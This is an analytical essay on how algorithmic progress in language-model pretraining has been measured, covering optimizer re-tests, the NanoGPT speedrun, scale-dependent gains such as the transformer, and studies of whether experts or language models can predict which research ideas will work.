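An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, though many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They measured speed by estimating how many tokens (words or pieces of words) AdamW would need to match a rival's final loss, and dividing by the number the rival had used.

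On the smaller models, each optimizer was tuned one setting at a time until no further change helped. Many earlier papers had used a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, a gain as large as most of those claimed for rival optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion weights, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast, and their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. In the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% on the benchmarks and Muon, one of the strongest rivals, averaged 66.98%.

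Small errors in tuning matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, work this out from a power law. If loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

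For language models, α can be as low as 0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore create the appearance of a large speedup or hide a real one.

Qiu and colleagues used this sensitivity to challenge the finding that gains shrink as networks grow. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a network gets wider. When they adjusted both by rules derived mostly from theory, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in networks with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong rules.

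Three members of the original team then published their own remedy, Hyperball, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Hyperball holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant so that training changes only its direction. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 10% without it. These two replies make it likely that the shrinking gains in the re-test came at least partly from how the testers set up the larger models. The evidence above 1.4 billion weights is limited. In one comparison at 8 billion, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers had picked the settings for both by hand.

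Hyperball also suggests that, contrary to the engineer's reply, it matters why a method works. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) challenges the usual explanations for Hyperball and attributes its behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training. The paper reproduces that behaviour by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule. If this is right, Hyperball's gains are real but its inventors' explanation is at least incomplete, and the better explanation points to a simpler change with the same effect.

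A fair test can still give different results depending on what researchers hold equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, followed most of the safeguards described above. They gave AdamW and Muon 23 candidate settings each, trained the chosen versions with five matched seeds, and froze every decision before using the test set once. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs when both had equal data. With equal time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on text, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time. The models were tiny, with at most 34 million weights, and faster code for Muon could reverse the result on text.

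### From small models to large ones

Researchers test ideas on small models to save compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and developers usually increase the two in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. At that rate, one run at 1.2 billion weights takes about as much compute as 85 runs at 130 million. The saving is only worthwhile if results from the small model also hold for the large one, and they can fail to hold for several reasons.

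One is that the improvement itself may fade. Suppose the baseline's loss follows $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's follows $A'\,C^{-\alpha'}$. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute the baseline needs:

$$\text{speedup} = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, the speedup is the same at every size. If α′ is even slightly smaller than α, the speedup shrinks as compute grows and eventually becomes a slowdown. Taken at face value, the re-test's figures imply that a speedup that falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over an 85-fold increase in compute would vanish after another sixfold increase, at about 3 billion weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues' own fit predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Researchers can't detect this trend from a small-scale test unless they repeat it at a second size.

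A change may also work at one model size and make training unstable at a larger one. Training with HybridNorm went normally in a 24-layer network but failed in a wider one with 28 layers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a known problem with HybridNorm's type of rescaling, which lets signals grow from layer to layer until training breaks down. As the dispute about optimizers shows, a good method can look bad on a large model because it was run with settings that suited the small one.

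The opposite error is to reject a change because its benefit is too small to see at first. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which mix each token's signal with those of the three tokens before it. At 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, a typical academic experiment, noise between seeds hid any benefit. Allen-Zhu then compared transformers with and without the layers at 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on at least a trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on a broad knowledge test.

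The idea for Canon layers had come from models with under 100 million weights, trained on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. So a small test can be informative if its score responds strongly to whatever the change affects. Scores on the ordinary benchmarks in the academic experiment did not respond strongly, even though the models in that experiment were more than ten times larger.

Because of these risks, labs test an idea at several sizes before adopting it, and check at each size whether the gain holds, grows or shrinks. A lab with enough compute for five runs at 1.2 billion weights could test five ideas at that size, or it could test 170 ideas at 130 million weights and then the best three at 1.2 billion.

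The small run then serves as the imperfect judge in the formula $r M_N$, where $r$ is the correlation between small-scale and large-scale results. Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that this correlation is high for telling good changes from bad ones. Both of the clear failures that finished training at 3 billion weights had also failed at 1.2 billion. But the small runs were little use for ranking the good changes, since the best at the larger size had been only seventh at the smaller one. A lab should therefore move several candidates from each round up to the larger size, not just the winner.

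### The hit rate of published ideas

Zhao and colleagues count about five of the more than 40 changes in the 2021 audit as meaningful improvements, or roughly 12%. Their own audit gives 5% on the strictest reading, and 37% if all seven changes that beat the larger baseline count as real. About one in ten is a reasonable central guess for changes to network design, but the true figure could be a few times higher. These figures cover only changes that held up in somebody else's code, mostly without new tuning, and some of the rest may work elsewhere. The main problem with optimizers was exaggeration, since several were faster than AdamW but by much less than their inventors had claimed.

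The hit rate of all the ideas that researchers try must be lower still, because published ideas have already passed their inventors' tests. Let $h$ be that hit rate, and suppose good ideas pass those tests 80% of the time and useless ones pass with probability $f$. The share of published ideas that are real is then

$$\frac{0.8\,h}{0.8\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

For this share to be 10% with $f$ = 5%, $h$ has to be about 0.7%. More useless ideas pass when baselines are weak, and with $f$ = 30%, $h$ has to be about 4%. These figures rest on the assumed 80%, and they imply that between one idea in 150 and one in 25 is a real improvement.

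The published literature is therefore a better source of ideas than undirected search, but not a reliable one. If 10% of published changes help, a lab testing them in random order needs ten tests on average to find one that does. With three seeds per test, that is 30 runs before the lab has tried anything at a larger scale.

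## What past progress was made of

If only about one in ten published changes holds up in someone else's code, progress came either from trying many changes or from a few that mattered a lot. Grad student descent would have produced many small gains, each built on the last.

### How fast methods have improved

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers estimate it as whatever improvement is left after they account for extra computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

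$$C = k \log F + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute differed. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

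$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data account for just over half of the improvement and extra compute for the rest.

These figures are rough because a small error in $k$ changes them a lot. The first two LLaMA generations imply a four- or fivefold gain each year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

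Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, can see compute figures that outsiders have to guess. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. Overestimating the compute used for recent models makes its contribution to progress look too large, so if Ho and colleagues' data contain the same error, methods have improved faster than sixfold a year. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use a lot of it to find the methods that reduce how much a finished model needs.

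In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the loss of OpenAI's models on unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Studies that divide progress into its parts mostly cover the slower years.

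### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants started from a copy of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI design with 124 million weights. Every record-holder publishes the code with a description of what changed, and the next contestant builds on it, so the contest is in effect grad student descent with a complete public list of the changes that worked.

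Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record made training only about 4.6% faster on average, but over 77 records these gains compounded to a 31-fold speedup.

An analyst working with the coding tool Claude Code sorted all 77 records by the depth of the idea:

- Shallow changes apply a library or adjust a setting. One contestant upgraded PyTorch, the software used to build the network, to a newer version.
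- Moderate changes adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise, such as raising the batch size (the number of examples per training step) in three phases.
- Deep changes bring a new idea or a non-obvious borrowing. Bigram Hash Embedding, for example, gives the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens.
- Breakthroughs are new research that others go on to adopt widely, such as the optimizer Muon.

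The analyst also sorted the records by where their changes came from. Imported changes use a technique from a paper or library unchanged, adapted changes substantially modify such a technique, and invented changes began in the contest.

Dividing the credit takes some care, because successive speedups multiply. Shallow and moderate changes gave a 21-fold speedup out of the total of 31. That looks like two-thirds, with a tenfold speedup left over for the deeper ideas. But 31 divided by 21 is about 1.5, so the deeper ideas made training only 1.5 times as fast. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

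$$\ln 31 \approx \ln 21 + \ln 1.5$$

$$3.43 \approx 3.04 + 0.39$$

Shallow and moderate changes accounted for 3.04 out of 3.43, or 89%. On this measure, a change that halves the training time counts the same whether it comes first or last.

| Kind of change | Example | Combined speedup | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By depth** | | | |
| Shallow or moderate | Lowering a cap on the network's output scores from 30 to 15 | 21× | 89% |
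| Deep or breakthrough | Muon | 1.5× | 11% |
| **By origin** | | | |
| Imported | FlashAttention 3, a library that speeds up attention | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | Shortcuts between distant layers, borrowed from an image network | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention | 1.6× | 14% |

(The shares by origin add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Contestants invented the technique behind one of the first 20 records and about a third of the other 57. These 20 or so inventions improved the record by about 2.4% each on average, compared with a little over 5% for the rest. Timing explains part of the difference, since most inventions came after contestants had used up the best-known techniques.

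Taken at face value, the speedrun strongly supports grad student descent as a model of progress, because nearly 90% of the improvement came from changes that needed no new idea from the person who made them.

### What the list of records leaves out

The contest lists only changes that worked, so shallow changes may dominate because contestants tried so many of them. On a log scale, shallow and moderate changes together produced about eight times as much progress as deeper ones. If contestants tried more than about eight shallow or moderate changes for every deeper one, the deeper changes produced more progress per attempt. Nobody knows the real ratio, but failures can be very numerous. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a 2% improvement in a related contest, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, that took AI agents about 10,000 runs.

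Somebody also had to invent the imported ideas. In the twelfth record, a contestant sped up training by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool. The change was shallow for the contestant, but it relied on a sophisticated tool that other engineers had built. Together, imported and adapted changes make up about 86% of the progress. That figure measures how much contestants gained from work done elsewhere, but the contest has no data on whether the original inventors relied on theory, trial and error, or both.

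Most of the contest's first 20 records also updated an old recipe with techniques that leading labs already used. The contest's 31-fold speedup in 22 months equals more than sixfold a year, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the same contest, spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. It also estimates that nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations rather than from running the hardware more efficiently.

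The contest may also poorly represent work on large models, since contestants can't change the training text and have to keep the model small. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. But together, the accumulated changes helped a model with 1.5 billion weights almost as much as they helped the small one.

Muon, the contest's third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models. The classification counts only the minutes Muon saved on a tiny model. If it saves even a tenth of the compute needed to train a very large one, it is worth far more than most of the other 76 records combined. I therefore think the 14% share for inventions understates their contribution to the field.

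### Two changes that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at several scales and came to a very different conclusion. An earlier study, also led by Ho, had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that total to particular inventions. They defined the gain from a new method as a function $f(C)$, where training with the new method on compute $C/f(C)$ matches training with the old method on compute $C$. Most earlier work had treated $f$ as a constant.

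The study began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. No single component, such as the activation function or optimizer, improved training efficiency by as much as a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7. The gains partly overlap, so a model of progress that treats them as independent overstates how quickly small changes add up.

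Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing four of the transformer's later improvements made about the same proportional difference at every size. They then extrapolated the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At that scale, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

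A further factor of 3.7, or 16%, came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was wrong partly because the team based it on small models, and following it wasted more compute as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that developers followed the 2020 advice, which is uncertain for many models. Everything else in their reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6, or 12%.

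A smooth trend can come from a steady supply of inventions, or from a single invention whose advantage grows with compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Grace, which found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems had improved in small steps along a fairly smooth curve. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year just because developers train with more compute each year. If we compare the same models with an ordinary transformer instead, the gain is a constant factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero.

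The factor of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and training a model of that size on the usual 20 tokens per weight takes about $10^{17}$ operations. The estimate for 2023 is for a budget roughly 100,000 times larger. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. Melis and colleagues' audit showed how much an LSTM can gain from better tuning. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. Training a large, carefully tuned LSTM would be a better test, but few labs have a reason to do it.

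The two accounts can be reconciled, because both show modest progress at small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calculates that, for models trained with about $10^{18}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a gain of 1.58-fold a year, very close to the speedrun's 1.61. The match is partly luck, since for 2019 to 2023, which both methods cover, one predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold and the other 6.77-fold. The speedrun could hardly have found anything like the switch to the transformer, because contestants began with a transformer and couldn't make it larger.

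*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence for scale-dependent gains but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because their compute was growing. A lab that expects four times as much compute next year has good reason to keep a method that will use it. With a fixed budget, the same researchers might have found other improvements. The speedrun supports this, since contestants found large gains on fixed hardware, but the evidence is weak because they borrowed most of their ideas from a field whose budgets were growing.

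### Data and later training

Neither study measures the effect of better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data made training 12.0 times as efficient and the newest model recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a log scale, data account for about 66% of the gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a lab didn't need a particular recipe to benefit from better data.

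The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on much more of the web and filter it more carefully, in one case with a program that learns to predict which text will improve a model. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. Data selection is one of the best cases for trial and error, because a researcher can compare two filters without knowing why one is better.

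Two-thirds is probably too high a share for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity and gains a lot from careful data filtering, while a large one can learn from a bigger, messier dataset. They also argue that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A method that stops a large run from breaking down may save no compute on a small one, and so not count as progress in their experiment.

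Studies of pretraining also leave out gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

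| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Pretraining of a small model on fixed text | 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at $10^{18}$ operations | Pretraining, without better data | 2012–2023 | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, including better data | 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute of each year | Pretraining, without better data | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
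| Ho and colleagues | Capability of frontier models, including later training | Up to 2025 | 6× |

The estimates rise as they include larger models, better data and later stages of training. Ho and colleagues' figure is the most uncertain, but it is the only one that covers all three. The detailed evidence about small changes comes from the rows at the top of the table, which show the least progress.

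### Does compute produce the insights?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who argued early on that language models would keep improving with size, has made the boldest case for trial and error. Branwen once believed that AI would require deep insight and difficult mathematics, but argued in a 2024 conversation, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, that trial and error and luck play "enormous roles" everywhere in the field, and that both require compute.

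According to this argument, neural networks are so fragile that a slightly wrong setting can make a good idea fail. A researcher with only enough compute for a few runs will usually see the idea fail and give up. A researcher with more compute keeps trying until something works, and can then simplify it and find out why it works. Researchers leave most of this out of their papers and tell "a nice sounding story" about how the idea arose. As a result, researchers who know they got lucky assume that other labs work by insight.

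Branwen's main example is the ResNet, a network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. ResNets transformed image recognition in 2015, but according to Branwen the idea had already appeared in print in 1988, worked at a scale too small to be useful, and been forgotten. Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used a simple design already two years old, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do.

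Gundlach and colleagues' results support Branwen's view of testing. Most of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale, and experiments on small models led Kaplan's team to the wrong rule for balancing model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some new methods might perform worse than old ones on small models but better on large ones. A lab without much compute would reject such a method, however good its researchers' judgment was.

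The case is weaker for where ideas come from. If somebody published the ResNet in 1988, a shortage of compute didn't prevent the idea, though people only learned how valuable it was decades later, when they had more compute. Muon, which rests partly on a mathematical argument, came out of a contest in which a full 45-minute run cost about $20 at 2024 rental prices, so inventing it didn't take a supercomputer. Cheap runs did let people try many things, which fits Branwen's emphasis on trial and error.

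Branwen also asks how algorithms can matter so much when many different designs work well given enough hardware. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the choice of design matters a great deal. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so an LSTM would need more than four years of that growth to make up a factor of 352 with compute alone. It would take even longer because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow.

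Neither the speedrun nor Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction can settle how researchers found their best ideas, because both measure an idea's value after someone found it. Published accounts are little help if Branwen is right that researchers misreport in their papers how they found their ideas, and Gencoglu and colleagues' complaint about explanations invented afterwards gives some reason to believe him. But the same problem weakens Branwen's own case, which rests largely on those papers. Better evidence would come from asking researchers to predict which ideas will work before anyone runs the experiments.

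## How well people can tell which ideas will work

A simple test of judgment is to describe two ideas to somebody, leave out the results, and ask which idea did better. Guessing gets half of the pairs right. A short formula turns a higher score into the correlation $r$, the earlier measure of a judge's quality. If the judge's opinions and the true values follow a joint normal distribution, the judge ranks a random pair correctly with probability

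$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A judge with r = 0.2 is right on 56% of pairs, one with r = 0.4 on 63%, and one with r = 0.7 on 75%. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only seven points, but in the earlier example it helped as much as having about 57 times as many ideas.

### Experts against a trained model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark of this kind for AI research. (This Wen is not the one who re-tested optimizers.) They used a language model to extract methods and results from conference papers. They paired methods only if the same paper had compared them on at least three benchmarks, because results from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. The method that won on more benchmarks counts as the better one. Papers tend to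 describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the team summarised each rival from the paper that introduced it.

To test how well people do, the team recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. They had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Taking the majority vote within each group, they were right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

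Other results from the test also look like guessing. The team picked the highest-scoring researcher on each topic, based on these same pairs, and together those five people were right 60.0% of the time. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the best score among them would average about 69%. The experts sided with their own majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for coin-tossers.

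Still, 45 pairs are too few to show that experts have no skill. A panel with a true accuracy between about 35% and 63% could have got 22 right, and the top of that range corresponds to a useful r of 0.4. The pairs were also harder than most. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 64.4% of them, compared with 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

That system is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which the team trained on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a program that looks up related papers. It got seven more pairs right than the experts did, which could be luck. But the team scored it more strictly than they scored the experts, showing it every pair twice, in both orders, and giving credit only if it chose the correct idea both times.

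This rule also casts doubt on the team's conclusion that models without the special training did no better than guessing. A model that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before training, so the untrained models may have had some skill.

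The system scored 77% after training on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored about 48%. The version trained on outcomes is closer to research taste than to understanding, because it picks winning ideas without an explanation that helps it choose.

A model could also score well if it had access to the results. To prevent this, the team included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and let the lookup program retrieve only earlier papers. The team also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

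The answers counted as correct also come from the inventors' own comparisons, which are often biased, as the earlier audits showed. A system trained on these results may partly learn which method the inventors favoured. It was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, so it doesn't simply pick the newer idea, but it could be less accurate on independent re-tests.

### Predicting experiments that somebody then ran

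Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used new experiments instead of published results. They had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs on eight machine-learning tasks, then ran the changed programs. Five models predicted each new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change. The best model's predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of 0.70 with the real outcomes ($R^2$ = 0.49). The worst model's, from Kimi K3, had a correlation of 0.36. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas.

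Suppose a lab has 12 ideas and enough compute to run one. By the earlier formula, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would be about as good as the best of five ideas picked at random, and the idea Kimi K3 ranks highest would be about as good as the best of two. With Opus 5.5 choosing, the lab would need one run to get a result that would otherwise take about five.

That is probably too generous, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. They wanted plausible proposals rather than sabotage, and many ideas moved the score in the opposite direction from the one intended. Even so, a mix of ideas meant to help and ideas meant to harm is easier to sort than a real list of candidates, which are all meant to help. Accuracy also varied by task. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

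Other tests give lower figures. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models chose the better solution in 61.5% and 58.8% of 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions. Always picking the more complex solution was right for 50.8% of pairs.

Mule and colleagues trained a small model (8 billion weights) on pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% under the both-orders rule, against 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On pairs from recent papers in other fields, its score fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5. Those pairs included many close calls, which may explain some of the drop. Another version, trained to explain its choices, often produced the explanation that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

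None of these three tests included people, so they can't show whether the best models now judge ideas better than experts do.

### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers usually rate an idea by how promising it looks. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings hold up once the idea is carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea to carry out. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the projects from 1 to 10, and the team compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the ideas alone in an earlier study.

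| Score | Source of idea | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | People | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Effectiveness | People | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |

Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones. Afterwards they scored lower, although with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

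Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Nearly all reviewers who saw results took them into account, and they also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. The AI agent tended to propose ambitious studies with human volunteers. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects, but leaving those six out barely changed the result.

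The correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out best measures how well reviewers could judge ideas. For the overall score, it was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. Taken at face value, the early ratings were nearly useless for predicting which ideas would work. But with 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be as high as about 0.57, and disagreement among reviewers lowers the measured correlation.

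The ideas may also have been too similar in quality to rank. All were methods for prompting language models, and an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major conference. The people who wrote ideas for the study may have kept their best ones for themselves.

### Agreement with experts

Some tests of research judgment use expert opinion instead of results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, because much safety research has no score that shows whether it succeeded. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings.

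Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time. Afterward, the match was 49% across all ratings but 68% for ratings in which the researcher felt strong confidence, so discussion helped only where people were already confident. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how a technique would behave, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to misreading the text.

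The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance.

Agreement says little about whether the experts are right. Suppose two experts each pick the better proposal with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

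$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% then means each is right about 62% of the time. If they share some mistakes, they agree more often than this formula predicts, so their accuracy must be lower than 62%. Low agreement therefore means experts can't be very accurate, but high agreement doesn't show that they are, because people with the same training may share the same wrong beliefs.

Tong, Li and colleagues used a different measure, citations, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. It was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which didn't have that training. The team then used a similar model as a judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about four times out of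 five, but nobody carried the ideas out. That is a serious gap, because Si and colleagues' results show that ideas that appeal to readers can lose their advantage once somebody tries them.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses a similar signal, the prestige of the places where researchers in a field published their work.

| Test | What counts as the right answer | People | Best model |
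|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Published benchmark results | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | Scores of finished programs | Not tested | 61.5% |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboard results | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Tong and colleagues | Number of citations | Not tested | 82.7% |
| Baig and colleagues | An experienced researcher's preference | 77% | 60% |

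A model predicted results better than people did, even though people were better at predicting other people's preferences. These findings are compatible because experts have an advantage in guessing what similar experts will like. Only the first three rows are direct evidence on whether judgment can replace trials.

### Random search as a yardstick

Another way to measure the value of judgment is to remove it and see how much worse the search gets. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio did this for hyperparameters in 2012. The usual automatic method was grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. They showed that random combinations do as well with far fewer trials, because usually only a few settings matter. If only one of two settings matters, a grid of nine runs tries three values of it, while nine random runs try nine. On a network with 32 settings, they also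 compared random search with a careful mixture of hand-tuning and grid search. Random search did equally well on four datasets, better on one and worse on the others.

In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar made a similar comparison for programs that design neural network architectures. Picking designs at random from the same set of possibilities came close to or beat the leading methods.

A short calculation shows why random search is hard to beat. If a share $q$ of all combinations is good, the chance that at least one of $n$ random trials is good is

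$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With q = 5%, 60 random trials have a 95% chance of finding a setting in the top 5%, however many settings there are. This supports the case for trial and error, because the person running the trials needs no other knowledge of the problem.

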